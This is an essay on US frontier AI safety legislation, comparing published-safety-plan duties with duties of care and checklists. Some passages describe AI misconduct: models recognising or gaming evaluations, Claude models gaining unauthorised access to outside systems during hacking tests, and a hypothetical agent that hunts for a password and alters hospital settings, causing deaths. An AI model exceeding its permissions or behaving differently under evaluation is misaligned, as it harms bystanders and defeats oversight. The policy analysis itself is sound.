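A legislature can require each developer to publish a safety plan stating how it will be careful, instead of imposing a general duty of care and leaving courts to decide what that means. The state can then penalise the developer for breaking the plan or for misleading people about the risks. California, New York and Illinois have adopted this kind of duty since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the shift from liability towards transparency partly to the controversy over that bill.

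SB 1047 would already have required developers to follow their own safety plans and to state the plans' requirements objectively enough for a third party to check compliance. But a developer that followed a poor plan could still have broken the law, because the plan also had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care. Later legislators kept the duty to follow a plan but mostly dropped the test of whether the plan was good enough.

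### What the three laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto. Its main duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a "frontier AI framework", the law's term for a safety plan. The plan must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

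A company can meet a requirement to describe how it "approaches" outside evaluation by writing "we use outside evaluators when we think they would help," even if it never uses one.

A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to publish or send a required document, does not report a critical safety incident, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or does not comply with its own plan. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. To obtain a penalty, the state does not have to show that anyone was hurt or in danger, which SB 1047 would have required. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause names only the large ones. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

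New York and Illinois copied most of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same core template. New York's final RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) demands slightly more of the plan, which must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. The Illinois Senate's version of SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) uses California's word "approaches" instead of "handles", but also requires a yearly audit.

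| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plan must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject | How it "approaches" each subject |
| Start of the duty to have a plan | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
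| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No | No | No |

### What remains of a standard of care

None of the three laws requires developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes. SB 53 comes closest in its opening findings, where the legislature declares that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York's legislature repeated the sentence almost word for word. Findings impose no duties, though a court can consult them when it interprets the rest of a law.

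The definition of a plan sets a low minimum. A "frontier AI framework" consists of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a page of reassuring principles would probably not qualify. But "mitigate" only means to make less severe or less likely. A filter that stops half of all dangerous requests and one that stops 99.9 percent both mitigate the risk. The law does not specify how much mitigation is enough, and a court that tried to would be close to deciding what care was reasonable.

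The rule about misleading statements still contains a reasonableness test. All three laws exempt a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that a new model cannot help anyone make a pathogen. The executive believes this but has not read the company's own test results, which suggest otherwise. The statement is honest but probably not reasonable, so the company could be liable for it. A court would have to decide what a sensible executive would have checked before speaking. Developers therefore have a statutory duty to take care in what they say about catastrophic risk, but not in how they build and release models.

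Ordinary negligence law still covers that conduct. Each of the three laws adds its duties to those under other laws, and SB 53 expressly preserves existing rights and remedies. People injured by a model can still sue its developer for negligence, and the outcome is no easier for the developer to predict than it was before.

### The ban that New York repealed

New York's legislature came closer than California's to keeping a substantive standard. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill also required "appropriate safeguards" against such a risk and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

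The Future of Privacy Forum listed the ban under strict liability. As with SB 1047's ban on release, that is right only if courts would have considered how dangerous the model actually was, rather than what a careful developer would have known.

The bill's supporters thought these terms were clear enough to enforce. In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, the bill's sponsor compared the bill to a New York law that requires companies to maintain "reasonable" security for consumer data. The state's Attorney General has won lawsuits and settlements under that law. This is good evidence that a state can enforce a duty of reasonableness against technology companies. It is weaker evidence that frontier developers would know what to do, because companies can learn what regulators expect from frequent data breaches, while catastrophes are too rare for developers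 to learn the same way.

The Institute for Law & AI defended the bill on more practical grounds, arguing that if laws like RAISE failed, the likely result was a worse law or none at all.

Governor Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that California's text replaced much of the original. The amendment actually repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that doesn't ban the deployment of unreasonably risky models. It also postponed the law's effective date to January 1, 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so on the dates alone, the ban seems to have been in force for about a week in March 2026.

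The new article bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share of the cost of administering the law and filed a disclosure statement giving its addresses, main owners and contact people. New York can therefore penalise a company for releasing a model without meeting these requirements, but this law gives it no power to penalise a company merely for releasing a model that is too dangerous.

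New York kept a way to make the law more demanding. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules. The office could specify what describing a plan "in detail" involves, and it can consider further reporting and publication requirements. It probably could not bring back the ban, because the legislature has just repealed it and the examples of new rules in the text all concern information.

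### How far this cures the vagueness

A developer that wrote its own rule has little basis for claiming that it didn't know what the rule required. If a company promises that outside experts will test each model for four weeks, its engineers know what to do and a court can tell whether they did it. The penalties are also predictable. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer.

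The approach also suits a field in which the companies know more than the state. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, similarly argues that acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions while the government collects evidence about them and checks the companies' claims.

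But the same guide, published more than a year after Newsom signed the law, lists how detailed the plans should be among the choices California still has to make. This open question resembles xAI's complaint about the length of summaries under California's training data law. SB 1047 required plans to be detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance with them. The earlier print of RAISE would have made developers state their requirements specifically enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. None of the three enacted laws includes such a clause.

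That omission matters because a developer that writes a precise plan takes on more legal risk than one that writes a vague plan. Suppose one company promises four weeks of outside testing and does three, which breaks its plan. Its competitor promises "testing appropriate to the model's capabilities" and does two days, and the Attorney General would have to prove that two days were not appropriate. The competitor has in effect written itself a duty of reasonable care, but it chose the wording and can change it. Companies' lawyers will therefore advise them to promise less or to use vaguer terms.

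Courts could do a little to hold developers to vaguely worded plans. In contract cases they often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it, and the California legislature directed courts to interpret SB 53 liberally. But courts also tend to read penalties narrowly, and a judge might reasonably hesitate to fine a company for breaking a promise with no clear meaning.

A developer can also weaken its plan when the plan becomes inconvenient. The company in the earlier example promised four weeks of attacks on a mock power grid, stopped after one and published its model's weights. Under SB 53 it plainly failed to comply with its own plan, but it could have changed the plan first. The law gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it, and does not require the developer to wait before acting on the change. The company could have cut the test to one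 week on Monday, published the weights on Tuesday, and published the change and its justification weeks later.

The state could argue that only a published plan counts, so the old promise still applied on Tuesday, or that the company misled people by leaving the old plan on its website. The text does not clearly settle either point. Under a duty of reasonable care, the company would have gained little from the amendment, because a court would have asked whether stopping after one week was careful.

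Even without an amendment, the company might decide to break its promise and pay the penalty. If the model would earn $100 million a month, releasing it three weeks early is worth about $70 million, and the maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. The company would worry more about its reputation and the negligence suits that might follow a disaster, where the broken promise would be strong evidence against it.

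SB 53 gives the developer with inconclusive virology tests a much clearer rule than SB 1047 would have. The developer can release its model unless its own plan forbids it. If the plan requires it to hold back a model only when tests show a dangerous ability, SB 53 allows release after inconclusive tests. The developer no longer has to guess how a court would judge its decision, at least under the statute. Whether the model is dangerous remains uncertain, and the public bears more of that risk.

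### Finding out whether a developer kept its promises

Most breaches of a plan would happen inside a company, where the Attorney General cannot see them. California depends largely on developers' published accounts of their own compliance and on employees who report problems. SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version of New York's bill also protected employees, but the final version does not.

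Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent firm every year to report whether they have "substantially complied". *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors measure compliance against the companies' own standards. It adds that New York negotiators dropped a similar requirement from RAISE, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the industry's campaign against the Illinois bill.

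Anthropic's position is consistent with its concern in 2024 about SB 1047's auditors having to judge "reasonable care". An Illinois auditor has the easier task of checking whether the company followed its own plan. That check is useful only if the plan is specific, because an auditor could certify full compliance with a plan that commits the developer to very little. This is one form of the compliance on paper that critics of checklists fear.

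The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose their risks and leaves investors to decide whether to buy. The comparison describes the law well, but it also shows a limit of disclosure. An investor who reads about a risk can decline to buy, but someone who lives near a power station that a model attacks can't avoid the risk by reading a safety plan. Disclosure protects that person only if someone else acts on it, such as a regulator, a large customer or a legislature. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) similarly argued that "mere transparency is insufficient", noting that several developers had themselves reported growing risks of biological misuse.

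### Plans in the proposals of 2026

A published plan could also replace negligence liability, as Senator Bill Cunningham proposed in Illinois in February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from SB 315, a developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms if it had published a safety plan and a transparency report and had not caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. This safe harbour would have protected a developer that was merely careless. It would also have been very easy to qualify for, since the bill's synopsis mentions publishing the plan but not following it, although ignoring one's own plan might sometimes be reckless. SB 315 instead left negligence law in place.

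The most detailed federal text, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dated July 22, is meant to strengthen the plans themselves. Like SB 53, it says that a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a plan. But it would also give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue "minimum requirements" for plans, and would require the Under Secretary to review them every year. If those requirements were strict enough, a developer could no longer choose an empty plan, but the bill specifies only which subjects they must address, not how strict they must be.

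The FRONTIER Act also contains a substantive standard for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years. Federally licensed private organisations would assess whether these developers' plans and practices achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each.

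That definition resembles the Hand formula but is more lenient. Hand compared the cost of a particular precaution with the harm it would prevent. The FRONTIER Act compares all of a model's benefits with all of its remaining risk. Suppose a model offers benefits of $10 billion and carries an expected catastrophic loss of $2 billion, which a $5 million safeguard would cut in half. A developer that skipped the safeguard would be negligent under Hand's test, because it would have saved $5 million by leaving people exposed to another $1 billion of expected loss. Its mitigation would still be acceptable under the bill's definition, because the $10 billion in benefits exceeds the $2 billion in expected loss. Developers of more useful models could therefore leave more avoidable risk in place.

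The definition does not make the standard much more precise than "unreasonable risk" either. Somebody still has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and now must also forecast the model's benefits. The bill gives this work to the licensed assessors, who would propose their own methods and measurements to the Under Secretary. An assessor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. Assessors would therefore have good reason to be cautious, and developers could consult them before a release. Both are advantages over waiting for a jury, but a private assessor would face much the same difficulty that Anthropic saw in SB 1047's audits.

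Other federal proposals are harder to compare because less of their wording is public. The duty of care that senators were discussing in September 2026 is known only from press reports, so it is unclear whether the operative words would be "reasonable care" or something narrower. Coverage of Anthropic's leaked draft bill gave its threshold for a catastrophe, but a threshold does not determine how hard a developer must try to prevent one. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer put forward an outline, not statutory text. In each case the choice of verb will matter more than the label "duty of care", because it can determine whether a developer satisfies the duty by publishing a plan or whether a court can reject that plan.

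Federal law could also change how the state laws work in practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making developers implement and publish safety plans, despite the federal government's opposition to state regulation. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI Framework* that a federal framework must override state laws to avoid a costly patchwork. If Congress overrode only statutes like SB 53, developers would follow one set of rules about plans, and negligence law would continue as before. If it overrode negligence claims too, a federal plan requirement would completely replace the duty of care, and its minimum requirements would have to settle how careful developers must be, which juries decide now.

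California has begun to move away from letting companies write the rules. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, reviving the shutdown requirement from the bill he had vetoed, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The resulting recommendations came out on November 18. They call for the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards, and for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement.

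Newsom accused the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. SB 53 is open to a milder version of that charge, because it requires companies to write down their own safety procedures and fines them for departing from them. Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reported on November 26 that the governor wanted quick action on the proposals.

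The full name of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act, suggests the same preference for standards set by the state. The bill would also use the existing safety plans, by counting recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Every large developer would then have to write, publish and follow protocols for mitigating that risk, but would still decide how much mitigation to promise unless the state's standards specified it.

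## Fixed checklists and the risk of box-ticking

California's recent proposals would have the state, rather than developers, decide what safety requires. The most predictable way to do that is to list the required steps in the law, such as running certain tests, keeping certain records and protecting certain files. Supporters of a duty of reasonable care object that such a list goes out of date and encourages box-ticking, in which companies meet the requirements without achieving their purpose.

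### What a list does well

A legal requirement of four weeks of outside testing is as clear to developers as a promise in their own safety plans, and an inspector can easily check it by looking at a contract and a log. But judging whether the testing was good enough requires an expert in virology or computer security, and state attorneys general employ few such experts.

A list also makes it easier to treat companies equally. Two developers that skip the same test have broken the law in the same way, regardless of the Attorney General's opinion of their chief executives. In its suit against Colorado, xAI warned of a hostile official, but an official can also be too friendly to the industry. Under a duty of reasonable care, such an official can accept almost any excuse and call it a matter of judgment. If the law names a test and a company has not run it, journalists and legislators can see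 that the official is doing nothing. Companies can still lobby over what goes on the list.

A list may help employees who want to be careful argue their case inside a company. A safety team that wants three more weeks before a release can point to the legal requirement. Under a general duty, the sales team can argue that one week is also reasonable.

### The argument against lists

The case against lists has three premises:

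1. A list reflects what its drafters knew, and AI changes faster than legislators amend laws.
2. Companies spend their safety effort on the listed items, even where other work would reduce the risk more.
3. Completing the list then protects a company that knew of a danger the list left out.

If all three are true, a list can leave the public worse off than a vague duty would. But legislators choose whether complying with a list protects a company from liability. American courts usually treat safety statutes as a minimum, so a company can obey every one and still be negligent.

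Courts sometimes make exceptions to the usual rule that complying with a statute doesn't rule out negligence. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave aspirin to her baby. The label warned of a dangerous side effect, but only in English. California's supreme court acknowledged the usual rule but held that the manufacturer did not have to warn in Spanish, because legislators and regulators had chosen to require warnings only in English. A developer could similarly argue that a detailed list of AI tests shows that the legislature had considered which tests to require and rejected the rest. Drafters who want to avoid that result should state in the bill that completing the listed tests does not by itself satisfy the duty of reasonable care.

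The other two premises are factual, and other industries have tested them.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the instruments. Haynes and colleagues tried it in eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compares 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent and the complication rate from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

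Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before they introduced checklists with about 106,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, which could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. No single hospital had a statistically significant change in deaths.

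Checklists may still have helped in Ontario. The likely range runs from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise, and the small fall observed, if real, would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But a fall as steep as the one in the eight-hospital study would have brought the death rate down to about 0.38 percent, and the data rule that out. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since three-fifths had day surgery and a fifth had eye operations, but the death rate also fell only slightly among patients who stayed in hospital, from 1.71 to 1.58 percent.

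Box-ticking is one explanation. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals later reported using the checklist in 99 or 100 percent of operations, but the hospitals supplied those figures themselves, and such figures can be misleading. *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (Levy et al., 2012) describes 142 operations that researchers watched at an American children's hospital. The hospital had recorded full compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist for all of them, but the teams had carried out an average of 4 of its 13 items, and no team had completed them all.

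However, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals had introduced the checklist with a training programme or some other special effort, so most had done more than hand out a form. Urbach and colleagues could not observe what happened in the operating rooms. Perhaps staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks properly, or perhaps these hospitals were already doing most of what the checklist required.

The rest of the surgical evidence is mixed. One review of 25 studies is titled *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. Much of the evidence also comes from weak designs. Of the 13 studies in another review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, five compared patients before and after a checklist was introduced, and the rest followed groups of patients without assigning checklists at random. These designs make it easy to credit the checklist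 with improvements that had other causes. For example, *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links a checklist to 62 percent fewer deaths, but teams may complete checklists more often when the patient is stable and they are not in a hurry.

Better evidence for lists comes from Norway. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, randomised the order in which surgical departments began using the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Pronovost and colleagues (2006) had about a hundred intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, follow five listed practices when inserting tubes into large veins, such as washing hands and cleaning the skin with a particular disinfectant. Infections fell by up to two-thirds over 18 months. The programme had no control group. It also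 let nurses stop a doctor who skipped a step, which makes box-ticking harder.

Checklists seem to work best when people already know which steps help, tend to forget them, and repeat the task often enough to notice the results. Some AI precautions meet these conditions, such as removing a departing employee's access to a model's weights. Tests for dangerous abilities are different because developers release only a few major models a year, researchers disagree about which tests are informative, and nobody can count the catastrophes that a test prevented.

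### Symbolic compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how employers created equal opportunity offices and wrote antidiscrimination rules in response. She argued that such measures could show respect for the law while leaving hiring and promotion much as before.

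Judges then began to accept these measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Edelman and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' policies and procedures without asking whether they worked. Judges were especially likely to defer when a case depended on something about the employer that they could not observe directly.

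This research shows that box-ticking can also develop under a standard. The Civil Rights Act contained no checklist, but employers invented their own, it became common practice, and courts came to treat common practice as compliance. The same could happen under a duty of reasonable care for AI developers, particularly one like SB 1047's, under which courts were to compare a developer's safety plan with its competitors' plans. A judge cannot observe whether a model is dangerous, but can easily see that its developer has a safety team, a long plan and an auditor.

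Some of the employers' measures did help. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management, while making particular people or committees responsible for progress did more. The California Legislature's text of SB 1047 similarly required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for making sure employees and contractors followed the safety plan.

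The payment card industry's data security standard is a checklist of twelve main requirements, divided into many more specific ones. In September 2013 assessors certified that the American retailer Target met it. About two months later, attackers logged in with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor and took about 40 million card numbers. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee (2014), in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, reported that Target's security software had raised alarms and that the company had apparently not responded to them. An inspector who checks that monitoring software is running does not learn whether anyone acts on its warnings.

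The industry's defenders can point to Verizon's 2015 report on card security. Verizon investigates many data breaches, and the report said that in ten years it had not found one breached company that was fully compliant at the time. It also found that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. So the list may have been good even if the yearly certificate was a poor guide to compliance during the rest of the year. But investigators who search a hacked company for a missed item on a long list will nearly always find one, which makes the claim that compliance works very hard to disprove.

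Despite its certificate, Target paid more than $100 million to settle claims by card companies, banks, customers and states. Its experience supports the worry that companies can pass an inspection while remaining unsafe, but not the worry that passing shields them from liability.

### Making companies plan

A government can require companies to use particular equipment, achieve particular results, or plan how to control their risks. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that equipment rules work when companies are similar enough for one method to suit them all, and that rules about results work when inspectors can measure the results. Where companies differ and results are hard to measure, they suggest making each company analyse its own risks and write a plan to control them. Food regulators do this when they require a factory to identify the points where contamination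 could enter and to monitor each one.

Frontier AI seems to suit management-based regulation, because developers know their own models best and nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. The plans that California, New York and Illinois require from developers are regulation of this kind, as was the safety plan in SB 1047. Coglianese and Lazer also warned that if officials cannot measure the results, they will have trouble telling a good plan from a bad one, and a company whose interests differ from the public's may write a plan and not carry it out.

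Using data on about 31,000 American factories, Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, found that factories subject to state laws requiring plans for reducing toxic chemicals cut their toxic releases more than other factories did, for up to six years after the laws took effect. But factories also had to report their releases in pounds every year, so outsiders could see whether a plan was working, and AI developers have no equivalent number to report.

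AI companies also show signs of planning on paper. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a dispute between Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin criticised the company for creating, alongside its main safety policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Promising too much carries legal risk, so keeping a separate document for regulators doesn't prove bad faith, but an official who enforces only that document may be enforcing something less than the company's own idea of safety.

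### What happened to AI tests and risk reports

Developers' own experience supports the premise that checklists go out of date. According to a cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate research had saturated, meaning the models did so well that the tests could no longer measure further progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had the same trouble. The full title of a November post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

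A model that gets nearly every question right on a saturated test may well have the dangerous ability, so a law could still use a high score as a trigger for stronger safeguards. But the developer can no longer use the test to show that the model is safe, or to distinguish a somewhat dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

A low score on a test of behaviour can mislead as well. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or merely taught them to game the benchmarks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Listing a test in a statute could make these problems worse, because every developer would know years in advance which test its models had to pass.

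Companies also revise their own criteria quickly. The same Anthropic report describes changes made since the previous report, in February, to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If a legislature had copied the February thresholds into law, it would have been enforcing criteria that the company had replaced within about six months. However, fixing the thresholds by law would have stopped the company from moving them itself, which is a real advantage.

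Judgment has not obviously worked better than fixed checklists. Anthropic concluded in August that there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was itself "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

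Two other METR reviews followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but only because of evidence from outside the company's February report. The report relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarizing the results. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

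All of this would have complied with a law that only required developers to publish a risk report. An inspector with a checklist might have caught the miscounted answer, but the larger weaknesses appeared only when experts asked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, which favours relying on judgment over a checklist. But a court would struggle to use judgments like these, since reviewers who thought a report inadequate still believed its conclusion. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, and a developer accused of carelessness could make a similar argument to a jury.

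Some failures in 2026 were of a kind that checklists are good at preventing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. Under a law that required hacking tests, these tests would have counted as compliance, even though they caused the harm. But a good checklist would include confirming that test computers cannot reach the internet. It would also include a monthly check that safeguards are working, since Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical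 and biological misuse.

### Combining a list with a duty

A legislature can combine a list with a duty of care, and how it combines them determines who bears the uncertainty. For example, a developer might do everything on the list, but its engineers then find a serious danger that the list does not mention and tell their managers, who release the model anyway.

| Design | Who bears the uncertainty | What this developer would face |
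|---|---|---|
| General duty plus official guidance | The developer, though less as the guidance becomes more detailed | Probable liability; following the guidance helps but does not decide the case |
| Minimum list plus a duty of further care | The developer, for everything outside the list | Probable liability for ignoring the danger |
| Safe harbour | The public | No liability, unless the law makes an exception for known dangers |
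| Rebuttable presumption of care | Both sides; the state or the victims must overcome the presumption | Liability if they obtain the engineers' warning |

An agency can usually revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a law, and a developer with a better method can use it and explain why. But careful lawyers will tell their clients to follow the guidance exactly, so the guidance may become a fixed checklist anyway. The agency also needs enough expertise to write the guidance. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment guide, says California still needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluating models.

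SB 1047 used a minimum list, with required steps before training followed by a catch-all duty of reasonable care. One of those steps was a yearly review of the safety plan to keep up with new capabilities and industry practice. Developers have reason to dislike this design, because they pay for the listed steps and still cannot be sure they have done enough. For the public it is the safest of the four designs, because the general duty still applies in full when the list is outdated.

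Ohio adopted a safe harbour for data security in 2018. A company sued over a breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the federal government's or the payment card industry's. When the framework changes, the company has a year to conform to the new version. This partly solves the problem of outdated lists, as long as somebody competent keeps revising the framework. But "reasonably conformed" brings back some of the uncertainty that the safe harbour was supposed to remove.

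Legislators could deny the protection to any developer that knew of a serious unlisted danger, as the developer in the example did. But a company can avoid knowing about dangers by not looking for them, so the list would also have to require an open-ended search for new risks and a record of the findings. How hard a company had to search would again be a matter of reasonable care.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it complied with the act's specific requirements, but let the Attorney General try to prove otherwise. This kind of presumption seems to fall between a safe harbour and a minimum list. It may do little in practice, because a person suing for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and presuming that the developer was careful mostly repeats that burden. It would matter more if the law required unusually strong proof to overcome it,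 or if jurors took it as official approval. It could also encourage developers to take only the listed precautions, because the benefit of doing more would be unclear.

### A 2024 list and a model of late 2026

Suppose California had enacted a checklist instead of passing SB 1047. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to give it a multiple-choice exam on dangerous biology, run a set of hacking exercises, test whether it can copy itself to another computer, and let experts spend two weeks trying to make it answer forbidden questions. Developers and researchers were using all these kinds of tests in 2024. The law would also require the developer to protect the weights, keep records of its safety work and be able to shut the model down. It would expressly protect any developer that completed the checklist.

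In November 2026 a developer applies the list to an agent that can work for days on a company's computers. The agent scores 97 percent on the biology exam, as its competitors do. If the law only requires the developer to run the exam and publish the result, the developer can comply in an afternoon and learn almost nothing. If the law bans any model that scores above 80 percent, it bans every leading model, including those with strong safeguards, and the legislature will soon face pressure to raise or repeal the limit. A law that used the score to trigger extra safeguards would work better, but safeguards chosen in 2024 would probably include a filter on the model's answers and nothing to stop a harmful series of actions.

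The agent also solves every hacking exercise. It does nothing wrong in the copying test, but it writes in its reasoning that the situation looks like an evaluation. The only legal criterion is whether the model copied itself, so the developer records a pass. The experts chat with the system for two weeks and get no forbidden answers, but people will mostly use it for unattended work.

Meanwhile, the developer's own staff use the agent every day and notice that when it lacks permission to open a file, it sometimes searches old messages for a colleague's password. An engineer writes a memo recommending a two-month delay. Nothing on the list concerns this behaviour, and the managers release the agent on schedule. At a customer's hospital, it finds an administrator's password and changes settings it should not have touched. It shuts down the emergency department's computers for a day, and two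 patients die.

Under this law, the developer owes the families nothing. Under a minimum list with a duty of further care, or under a presumption, the developer would probably lose the case because of the memo. If the staff had never noticed the behaviour, the families would need an expert to testify that a careful developer would have monitored its own use of the agent. That would have been hard to argue in 2024 but much easier in late 2026, after several companies had disclosed incidents involving their agents. The duty of care would have become more demanding as people learned more, without any change to the statute.

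The list's requirements for security, records and shutdown would have lasted much better than its tests. A developer in 2026 still needs to protect its model's weights and be able to turn the model off. SB 1047 made roughly this division, fixing such controls in the statute and leaving the choice of tests to the developer under a duty of care. In the hospital case, the record-keeping requirement would preserve the engineer's memo, but if the law had already excused the developer, a court could not use the memo against it.
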